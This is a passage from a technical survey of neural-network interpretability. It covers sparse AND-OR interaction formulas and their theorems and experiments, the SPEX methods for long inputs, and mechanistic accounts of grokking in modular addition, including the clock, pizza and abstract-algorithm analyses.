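where |S| is the number of parts in S. Take two parts, a and b. Suppose the output is 0 when both are hidden, 1 when only a is visible, 0 when only b is visible, and 4 when both are visible. The effect of a alone is 1 − 0 = 1, and the effect of b alone is 0. The joint effect is 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3, which is what remains of the output after subtracting the separate effects. It works like a logical AND, since it contributes only when both parts are visible.

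Adding the effects of every set of visible parts to the output for the fully masked input always gives the recorded output exactly. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call this universal matching and treat it as one sign that interactions are faithful to the network. However, it holds for any table of 1,024 outputs, even random ones, because the formula only rewrites them as 1,024 coefficients. These are the coefficients of the polynomial in 0/1 coding, with 1 for a visible part and 0 for a hidden one. The claim therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large.

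### OR terms and the fitting objective

Some simple rules need a great many AND terms. Suppose a network recognises the sky if at least one of ten blue patches is visible. Expressed in AND terms, this rule takes all 1,023 non-empty sets of patches, with effects that alternate between 1 and −1. A single OR term would be enough. The group therefore extended its formula to

h(x') = Σ I_and(S) · [all parts of S are visible] + Σ I_or(S) · [at least one part of S is visible],

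where x' is a masked version of the input and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise.

With ten parts, this gives 2,048 weights for 1,024 outputs, so infinitely many combinations of weights fit equally well. In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, chose the combination that minimises

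Σ over all S of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|,

on condition that |h(x') − v(x')| ≤ ε for every masked version. They set the tolerance ε to 2% of the average difference in output between complete and fully masked inputs. Minimising absolute values tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so the method looks for a short formula among those that fit.

Without a tolerance, the method would be very sensitive to noise. Calculating the effect of a set of ten parts requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the error in the effect has a standard deviation 32 times as large, or 64%. As Ren and colleagues point out, the variance of the error for a set S is 2^|S| times the variance for a single output. A network with slightly noisy outputs could therefore appear to have many strong high-order interactions.

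### Three conditions, then two

The group has tried to prove that sparsity follows from the way the output changes as more of the input becomes visible. The 2023 theorem of Ren and colleagues uses AND terms only and assumes three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than M parts, where M is less than n.
2. The average output, taken over all ways of leaving m parts visible, never falls as m increases.
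3. The average output does not collapse when parts are hidden. With m' visible parts it is at least (m'/m)^p times the average with m visible parts, for some constant p.

If p is 1.5, for example, hiding half the parts leaves at least 35% of the average output. The theorem then limits how many interactions of each order can be salient, meaning that their effect exceeds a chosen threshold. This limit grows roughly as n^p, while the number of possible interactions of order k grows as n^k. The limit becomes much weaker when positive and negative effects of the same order nearly cancel out.

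To check the conditions, the team took 1,000 passages from a reading-comprehension data set, chose ten meaningful words in each, and had three language models predict the next word. They discarded sentences where a model predicted a word such as "the" or where the ten words barely raised the model's confidence. For the rest, p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was at least 5% of the largest effect in the sentence.

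| Language model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Salient interactions, average | Theoretical limit, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The limits are well below the 1,024 possible interactions, and the actual counts are even lower. Sentences that violated the second condition also had few salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity.

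Zhang and colleagues reduced the conditions to two. The average output must rise with each additional visible part, and it must rise smoothly, meaning that each increase differs from the next by at most C/n for some constant C. In the example with a and b, the averages for zero, one and two visible parts are 0, 0.5 and 4. The average rises by 0.5 and then by 3.5, so it meets the first condition, but the rise is far from smooth.

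These averages reveal something about interactions because an AND effect of order k is active in a known share of the masked versions with m visible parts. The curve of averages therefore limits what the effects of each order can add up to. From this, the team derives an upper limit on the number of salient interactions,

U = M / (η · ε).

Here M is the smallest total effect, added up over all orders, that can reproduce the curve to within ε. It is unrelated to the M in the 2023 theorem. The factor η, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the individual effects survives cancellation. If one pair of parts has an effect of 3 and another has an effect of −1, their total is 2 but their absolute sizes add up to 4, so η is 0.5. Dividing M by η gives the combined size of all the individual effects. Since each salient effect is larger than ε, dividing that combined size by ε gives an upper limit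 on the number of salient effects.

Suppose the outputs are scaled so that the complete input gives 1. Then M can't be much below 1, and with M = 1 and ε = 0.02 the limit is 50/η interactions. That is 133 for η = 0.376, the average the team measured in language models, and 202 for η = 0.247, the average in image classifiers. If η were 0.02, the limit would be 2,500, more than the number of candidate terms.

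The theorem does not predict η, so the team had to measure it. η exceeded 0.1 for more than 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image classifiers. But measuring η for an input requires first computing all of its interactions, and once those are computed, one can count the salient ones directly, without η.

The two conditions don't guarantee sparsity by themselves. For ten parts, they constrain only 11 averages, one for each number of visible parts, which leaves 1,013 of the 1,024 outputs free to vary. For example, one could take an output that rises in a straight line and add random deviations that cancel among all versions with the same number of visible parts. The resulting table meets both conditions, but it is mostly noise and has no short formula. The argument therefore relies heavily on the empirical finding that networks do not behave like this.

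Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their proof does not depend on the network's architecture, and suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other black-box systems. The proof is this general because it uses only a table of outputs, but for the same reason it does not explain how the system produced them.

### How few interactions the networks needed

The 2026 experiments covered three kinds of network:

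- four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), on 1,000 photographs;
- language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 100 sentences;
- PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional objects given as clouds of points, on 100 motorbikes.

Photographs and sentences had ten parts each, and motorbikes had nine. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks and did not differ noticeably between larger and smaller networks.

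The team then kept only the 100 largest terms for each input, added a constant, and compared the formula with the network on all masked versions of that input. R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.997 and differed little between networks.

The formula is about a sixth as long as the table it replaces. Picking one of 2,048 terms takes 11 bits, so if each weight takes another 16 bits, 100 terms need 2,700 bits. Listing 1,024 outputs at the same precision takes 16,384 bits. This compression is substantial, but only about half that in the examples where an 11-bit rule replaced a 128-bit table.

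Part of the sparsity must come from the fitting objective. For any table of 1,024 outputs, even pure noise, the objective has an optimal solution with at most 1,024 non-zero weights, so it can always remove about half the terms. This does not explain why fewer than 80 terms are salient.

The high R² is also hard to attribute to the number of terms alone. If the 1,024 outputs were independent noise, the 100 largest terms of the same polynomial in ±1 coding would reach an R² of only about 0.43. This comparison is rough because the AND-OR formula has twice as many terms to choose from and can fit noise somewhat better, but the networks' responses to masking still have much more structure than random outputs.

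### Do the same interactions recur?

A formula with 100 terms describes how a network responds when parts of one input are removed. Each sentence or photograph has its own formula. If these formulas had nothing in common, describing the network's behaviour on a million inputs would require a million formulas. The group therefore also requires that salient interactions recur across inputs of the same category.

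Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity and universal matching imply that the same interactions recur across inputs, since otherwise the network would have to encode a huge number of patterns. But the theorem doesn't rule this out. Each input could have a short formula while the collection of formulas kept growing, so experiments have to establish whether interactions recur.

Zhang and colleagues needed inputs with corresponding parts, so they marked nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye, in 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, and nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, in 100 motorbikes. For each set, they collected the 100 interactions that were most often salient into a dictionary. These dictionaries covered on average 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

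Some of this overlap is due to the small number of possible terms. With nine parts, only 90 possible AND and OR terms involve one or two parts, so a dictionary of 100 entries has room for all of them. If most salient interactions are of low order, the dictionary will cover most of them even if each face uses a different selection. It also records which parts interact but not how strongly, so each face still needs its own weights. Each of the two tasks had a single category, and people had matched the parts by hand. For ordinary photographs or sentences, it isn't clear which part of one input corresponds to which part of another.

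Different language models also share interactions. The team compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. An AND interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. The overlap was largest for single words and pairs of words. The team used only cases in which both models gave the same next word the highest probability, which probably increased the overlap.

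In a third comparison, the team split a set of small photographs into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They called an interaction generalisable if both networks had it. Generalisable interactions accounted for more than 70% of the total effect of single parts, but only 32.75% of the total effect of sets of six parts. Interactions that raised the score of the correct class were also shared more often (42.7%) than those that lowered it (31.6%).

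Comparing the overlap across orders favours the low orders, because they have fewer possible effects. Suppose each network had salient effects for eight of ten single parts, but for only five of the 210 possible sets of six. Two unrelated networks would then share about 80% of their single-part effects, ignoring signs, but only about 2% of their effects for sets of six. The 32.75% overlap for sets of six may therefore be better evidence of a common pattern than the 70% for single parts. The effects that the networks don't share are not necessarily due to overfitting, since two networks trained on the same half from different starting weights could also differ.

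### Two phases of training

The interactions also change during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network for 256 passes through the same kind of small photographs and computed its interactions on 200 other images at several stages. At first, medium- and high-order interactions became weaker and low-order ones became stronger. After eight passes, most of the effect came from single parts and pairs of parts. Later, when the network began to overfit, medium- and high-order interactions grew again.

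Learning in the second phase follows a similar order to that in other experiments, where networks learn the statistics of single inputs and pairs before those of larger groups. In the first phase, by contrast, the network starts with complex interactions and loses them. These interactions may be partly noise, because an untrained network's output carries little information about the image and the formula for I(S) amplifies small irregularities most in large sets.

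The team divided the effects at each stage by their average strength, because outputs grow enormously during training. The curves therefore show each order's share of the total, which can fall even if the network has not unlearned anything. The association with overfitting also comes from observing one training process. Testing whether high-order interactions cause overfitting would require suppressing them during training and measuring the effect on new images.

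### Choosing the parts and the masks

Each additional part doubles the number of masked versions, so the team uses only a few parts. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the network, and 20 require over a million. When the team checked the two conditions for image classifiers, it divided each picture into 25 blocks but had to merge them into 13 parts, which still required 8,192 runs.

Researchers therefore have to choose which parts of an input to test. The team selected meaningful phrases from the sentences by hand. For photographs, it took the ten blocks with the strongest average activation in an early layer of the network. Everything else remained visible in all versions. A formula for ten words in a 40-word sentence therefore describes the network only when the other 30 are present, and it may miss interactions that involve them. The size of the parts did not seem to matter in one small test,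 where Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions in a digit classifier from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7 and the interactions stayed about equally sparse.

The choice of mask can change the formula even when the network and the input stay the same. For example, suppose a network multiplies two numbers, both of which are 2. If hiding a number means replacing it with 0, the output is 0 unless both are visible, so the only effect is a joint effect of 4. If hiding means replacing it with 1, the output is 1 with both hidden, 2 with either one visible, and 4 with both visible. Each number then has an effect of 1 on its own, and the joint effect is also 1.

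A word or a region of a photograph has no equivalent of zero. Zhang and colleagues replaced words with a fixed list of numbers meant to carry no information, and image blocks with a fixed value inside an early layer. They hid a part of a motorbike by moving its points to the centre of the object. The networks never saw such inputs in training, so a formula may partly describe how they react to unfamiliar data. In related work, the group also used sparsity to choose the best replacement value. A sparse result is less surprising when researchers choose the value that way.

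Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network has learned, and that their formula is not fully equivalent to the network's function. They also say that the phrases a language model treats as units may differ from those a person would choose. But they consider interactions more fundamental than neurons, because the same interaction can appear in several networks, while the roles of individual neurons do not carry over. This supports using interactions to compare the functions networks compute, but not their mechanisms.

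### Short rules with long interaction formulas

Parity shows that a short program does not guarantee few interactions. Suppose a network computes the parity of ten input parts, with each visible part counting as 1. As more parts appear, the average output goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so it neither rises steadily nor changes smoothly. Writing parity as a weighted sum of AND terms requires all 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of parts, or 1,023 for ten parts. A set of k parts has the weight (−2)^(k−1), which is 1 for a single part and −512 for all ten.

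OR terms shorten the formula somewhat. The parity of two bits is "a OR b" minus "a AND b", two terms instead of three. But an exact formula for the parity of ten bits still needs an AND or OR term over all ten with a weight of at least 256 in magnitude. Since the output is never greater than 1, other terms must cancel nearly all of that weight.

Ren and colleagues tested this case by training a small network on the parity of ten digits until it made no errors on its 1,000 training examples. The network's value of p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with at most about 1.5 for the language models. Even with p = 9.9, the third condition allows the average output to fall to about a thousandth of its full value when half the parts are hidden. They think parity is not a typical classification task because it contains no patterns to recognise.

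This is a fair description of most photographs and sentences, but parity does have a pattern, although it takes many AND terms to express. In ±1 coding, parity is a single term, so whether a function counts as sparse depends on the coding.

Less extreme rules can also fail the test. Majority, for example, outputs 1 when at least six of ten parts are visible. Its output never falls as parts appear, and transformers learn it easily. But its average output jumps from 0 to 1 at the sixth part, which violates smoothness unless C is large, and the AND formula needs all 386 sets of six or more parts. Ren and colleagues list other exceptions, such as outputs that rise and fall periodically with the sum of the inputs. Sparse interactions are evidence for a particular kind of simplicity, in which small groups of parts contribute separately to the output. A network that counts, alternates or runs a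 loop could be just as simple and still fail the test.

### Inputs with hundreds of parts

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) at the University of California tested sparsity on much longer inputs in *SPEX*. They use the ±1 coding, also called the Fourier transform, in which each term switches sign whenever one of its parts is hidden or revealed. They chose it over fitting AND terms directly because small errors in the outputs stay small in the Fourier coding, while AND terms can amplify them. An earlier algorithm that searched for AND terms failed in practice for this reason. The Fourier formula can be converted to AND terms afterward.

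With 100 words there are about 75 million possible sets of five, so SPEX cannot check them one at a time. It searches for the large terms in four steps:

1. Run the network on carefully chosen groups of masked inputs. A calculation on each group's outputs sorts all possible terms into 256 bins and gives the sum of the terms in each bin. If only a few terms are large, many bins contain just one of them.
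2. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of words switched from hidden to visible or the reverse. The value in a bin changes sign if its large term shares an odd number of words with that set.
3. Read off the words in the term from the pattern of sign changes. The sets follow an error-correcting code, a method from telecommunications that recovers a message even if noise has corrupted part of it.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the bins again.

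This takes about 20,000 runs of the network for 100 words. Kang and colleagues warn that the procedure can fail if the network has no sparse structure, so its success is evidence of sparsity if the formula also predicts outputs it was not fitted to. They checked this with 10,000 new random masks for each input.

Researchers applied SPEX to two question-answering tasks and to film reviews of up to about a thousand words, which a small language model classified as positive or negative. Its formulas predicted the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. In one of the question-answering tasks, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered these combinations of sentences more often than other methods for finding interactions.

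Interactions can also help explain a model's errors. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people. In their version, the trolley was already heading away from the five, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards that answer. This combination is typical of the original problem, which suggests that the model was answering the original instead.

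In a second study, *ProxySPEX*, the same team (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when three words had an important joint effect, the pairs among them usually did too. They examined 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words and 20 image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 parts, running SPEX on each until its formula reached an R² above 0.9. They then took the strongest terms and removed one part at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest terms.

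ProxySPEX uses this hierarchy to reduce the number of runs. It fits a series of small decision trees, which split on one part of the input at a time, to the network's outputs on random masks, and then converts the trees to Fourier terms. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Keeping only the 200 or so largest terms gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all the terms from the trees. For a 512-word review, that is a tiny fraction of the 2^512 possible terms.

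This is the best evidence that sparsity is not just a product of using ten hand-picked parts. The team had no connection with Zhang's group, included all the words of a review, used a different coding, and tested its formulas on new masks. But the R² above 0.9 comes from two fairly small networks, one for sentiment and one for matching images with captions, and not from large language models. The hierarchy may also be less complete than it looks, since the team measured it among the terms that SPEX could find. ProxySPEX itself performed poorly on artificial functions that had high-order terms without the matching lower-order ones, as a parity over 20 words would.

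The random masks also test an unusual situation, because each one hides about half of the words. For a review of 512 words, roughly 95% of masks leave between 233 and 279 visible. A formula can reach a high R² on these fragments without describing what the network does when the text is nearly complete. Zhang's group avoids this problem by including every masked version of its ten parts, which is practical only because there are so few parts.

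Two hundred terms are also a lot to read. If each term involves five of 512 words and its weight takes 16 bits, the formula is about 1.4 kilobytes, roughly half the length of the review it explains. Converting the formula to AND terms can make it much longer, because one Fourier term over five words becomes up to 31 AND terms. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than separate scores for each word.

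The parts can also be components of the network instead of pieces of its input. In 5,000 trials, Butler and colleagues switched off a random selection of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded how many of 120 history questions the model answered correctly. They used the formula derived from these results to decide which heads to keep. The reduced networks did better on the remaining 111 questions than networks whose heads were chosen by scoring each one separately. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers. This experiment comes closer to the mechanism than masking words does, but it identifies only which heads depend on one another, not what they compute.

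## Modular addition: a network whose algorithm can be written down

Interaction formulas don't describe the steps by which a network produces its output. Researchers have worked out those steps in unusual detail for a small transformer that does modular addition. The concept here is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and most of the evidence concerns how the network implements it.

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 weights on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order.

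After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, after *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which first reported it. The delay depends on the amount of training data. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on at least 60% of the pairs, it generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 passes.

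### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It places each number x on several circles, with the coordinates cos(2πkx/113) and sin(2πkx/113). The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each circle, it combines the coordinates of a and b into those of the summed angle. This uses two trigonometric identities: cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β, and sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β.
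3. It compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c and adds up the results over all circles.

The sum is the logit of c, the score that determines how probable the network considers that answer:

logit(c) ≈ Σ over k of α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where α_k is the weight of each frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Take 100 + 20 at frequency 14. Each unit corresponds to 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. Leaving out full turns, 100 lies at 140.2° and 20 at 172.0°, so their coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.990, 0.139). The identities give

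cos: (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139) ≈ 0.67,

sin: (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139) ≈ −0.74.

These are the coordinates of 312.2°, which is where 7 lies on this circle, so 7 scores 1.

However, eight units make 356.8°, almost a full turn, so the wrong answers 15 (eight too high) and 112 (eight too low, wrapping around past 0) both score 0.998. The other frequencies separate them from the correct answer, as the table shows for equal weights.

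| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

With five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16. To put the correct answer 10 points ahead of every wrong one, a network using only frequency 14 would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500, while a network using all five would have to multiply them by only about 4. Larger scores require larger weights, so a penalty on large weights favours using several frequencies.

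### Checking the formula inside the network

The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million numbers. With the five frequencies fixed, a formula with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in these logits. Choosing five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits, and five 16-bit coefficients take another 80. Specifying the formula therefore takes about 100 bits, not counting its general form, while listing the answers to the training pairs takes about 26,000 bits.

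Nanda and colleagues tested the mechanism as well as the outputs by replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
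| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of the summed angles | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

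The formula does the task slightly better than the network. This counts against its fidelity, because the 5% of the variance it misses is something the network computes. If only the chosen answer matters, the formula's fidelity is close to 100%, but so is that of "a + b mod 113", which was known in advance. The trigonometric formula also describes the mechanism, since its terms correspond to parts of the network and can be used to predict correctly what happens when those parts are missing. A complete description of the mechanism would be longer, because it would also have to include the remaining 79 neurons and two attention heads that mainly amplify the inputs.

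Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from network to network. The description therefore kept the same general form, but researchers had to measure its constants again for each network. The formula fit less well for networks trained with 20% dropout instead of weight decay, explaining only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits.

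### Why the algorithm replaces the table

The sudden rise in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that the final network uses from the logits at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. It began to rise after about 1,400 passes, so the network had already begun to rely on the algorithm. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 9,400 passes, when the memorised answers began to fade and stopped interfering with the algorithm.

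*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the switch by the size of the weights. The paper uses "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. Reducing the training loss favors larger logits for the correct answers, and therefore larger weights, while weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. If one circuit produces the same logits as another with smaller weights, it is more efficient, and training strengthens it while weakening the other.

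A memorising circuit needs more weight for every pair it stores, whereas the algorithm works for new pairs unchanged. The algorithm is therefore more efficient above some critical number of training pairs. The network still memorises first because it learns the algorithm more slowly, for reasons that Varma and colleagues leave open.

This argument is like the one for the two-part code, but with the size of the weights in place of the number of bits. Weight penalties favour the exact rule here, unlike in the work on formal languages, because storing thousands of answers takes more weight than representing a few circles.

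Varma and colleagues tested several predictions. They measured the efficiency of memorisation by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose the algorithm. The team took networks that had learned the full table and continued training them on only a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to nearly zero, a reversal the team calls ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay barely affected the final accuracy. The result held for many other tasks too. The collapse shows that training did not favour the general rule as such, because the rule still fitted every remaining example when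 memorised answers replaced it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six settled at partial accuracy. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them.

### What later work disputes

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which the weights grew while a network began to generalise on modular addition. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have an effect similar to that of weight decay, which would make their account incomplete but not wrong.

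Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) go further in *When Data Falls Short* and say their experiments refute the link to weight decay. Their networks generalised without weight decay, even as their weights grew, when trained partly on the outputs of a network that had already generalised. But with neither weight decay nor such a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the pairs did not generalise within 15,000 steps. The experiments therefore show only that a network can generalise without shrinking weights when a teacher provides the solution.

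A rival account explains grokking by the overall size of the weights rather than by competition between circuits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used this account to produce grokking on images and text and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width generalised at similar average weight sizes, which supports the idea of a threshold. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that weight size controls the delay before generalisation, but does not claim that this holds universally. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that grokking also occurs with other penalties, including ones that favour sparse or low-rank weights.

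Grokking also doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and other models that have no circuits. The evidence for the algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network comes from the analysis of its weights and activity, not from the shape of its learning curve.

Efficiency also does not explain why training builds circles, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes this question as not fully answered. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a two-layer network adopts. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task does not always lead it to a single frequency.

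### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and called the angle-adding procedure the clock. The clock requires multiplying coordinates of a and b, which attention can do. In networks where attention gave every position the same fixed weight, they found another procedure, called the pizza.

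The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. 7 + 11 also makes 6, and its midpoint lies in the direction of 9. These midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. A network can identify the line using only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute.

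The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both lie at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close and produce a weak signal. The pizza formula for one circle includes this weakness as an additional factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

Both formulas give the correct answer the highest logit on every input, but they can be distinguished by the sizes of their logits. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles, this network was right on 91.4% of pairs, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

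When the team gradually increased how much the attention could vary, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more variable attention before they switched, and some networks may combine both algorithms.

Many networks did not fit either description. Among networks with perfect accuracy on new pairs, only 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers placed the numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the rejected networks may still use sines and cosines. But perfect accuracy on a task with a known short rule did not guarantee that anyone could write down the network's mechanism.

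### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

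113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still groups the possible answers. On the circle with frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, so a neuron that responds to part of this circle responds to a series such as 7, 15, 23 and 31. McCracken and colleagues call such a series an approximate coset. On the circle with frequency 41, neighbours differ by 11. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group, and only the correct answer fits all of them well.

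The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the network picks them at random and weights them equally, six are enough at a modulus of 113 for a 90% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.6 points above every other. A modulus ten times larger requires only two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. Those used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

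The tests covered networks with one to four layers, both transformers and plain multilayer perceptrons, under many training settings. In many of these networks, replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves left accuracy unchanged. Separate waves for a and b were enough to fit the first layer, but fitting later layers of transformers also required waves that depend on a + b.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in trained networks. They analysed all neurons with the same frequency together, including those of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network, not the circle that the clock algorithm predicts. This challenges the accepted account of the middle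 step, where the network combines the two numbers, but does not dispute the circles at the start.

Such a network therefore has several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and those that cover more networks predict less about each one. "a + b mod 113" covers every network that solves the task but does not explain how they solve it. The abstract algorithm covers many architectures but does not predict which pairs produce weak logits. The pizza formula does predict this, but it covers fewer networks. A description that includes a network's frequencies and coefficients applies only to that network.

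Two descriptions can also differ because one is wrong. McCracken and colleagues recount that Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric algorithm to networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. Both accounts were short and mathematically natural, so those properties could not be used to tell which was correct.

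### Strong regularisation and a regular task

The training procedure was unusually favourable to a clean algorithm. Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 1, while the default in the software library PyTorch is 0.01. At their learning rate, any weight that the training examples do not reinforce shrinks by 0.1% per step, to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 steps. With the default setting, such a weight would keep about 90% of its size, and parts of the memorised table could remain alongside the algorithm. Their networks did not generalise without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay.

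The task is also unusually regular. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b never changes the answer, and rotations have the same property. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the circular arrangement of the numbers from this kind of regularity and predicts similar arrangements for other modular operations. Researchers could recognise the sines and cosines because mathematicians had long used them for such problems, and they could check the formula on every possible input. They usually can't do either when the inputs are photographs or sentences.

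Even under these conditions, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues think that analyzing larger models will require automated methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism during training.

Varma and colleagues also point out that their explanation requires a memorising solution and a general one with nothing in between, so that training moves cleanly from one to the other. A realistic task such as language modelling instead needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. Weight decay could then favour some general circuits without removing the memorised answers around them.

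## Extracting programs and formulas automatically

The analysis of modular addition depended on people recognising sines and cosines in the weights. Automatic extraction instead searches for a short program and checks it against the network. This also tests the claim that the concepts networks learn often have short symbolic descriptions, because the search can succeed only if such a program exists.

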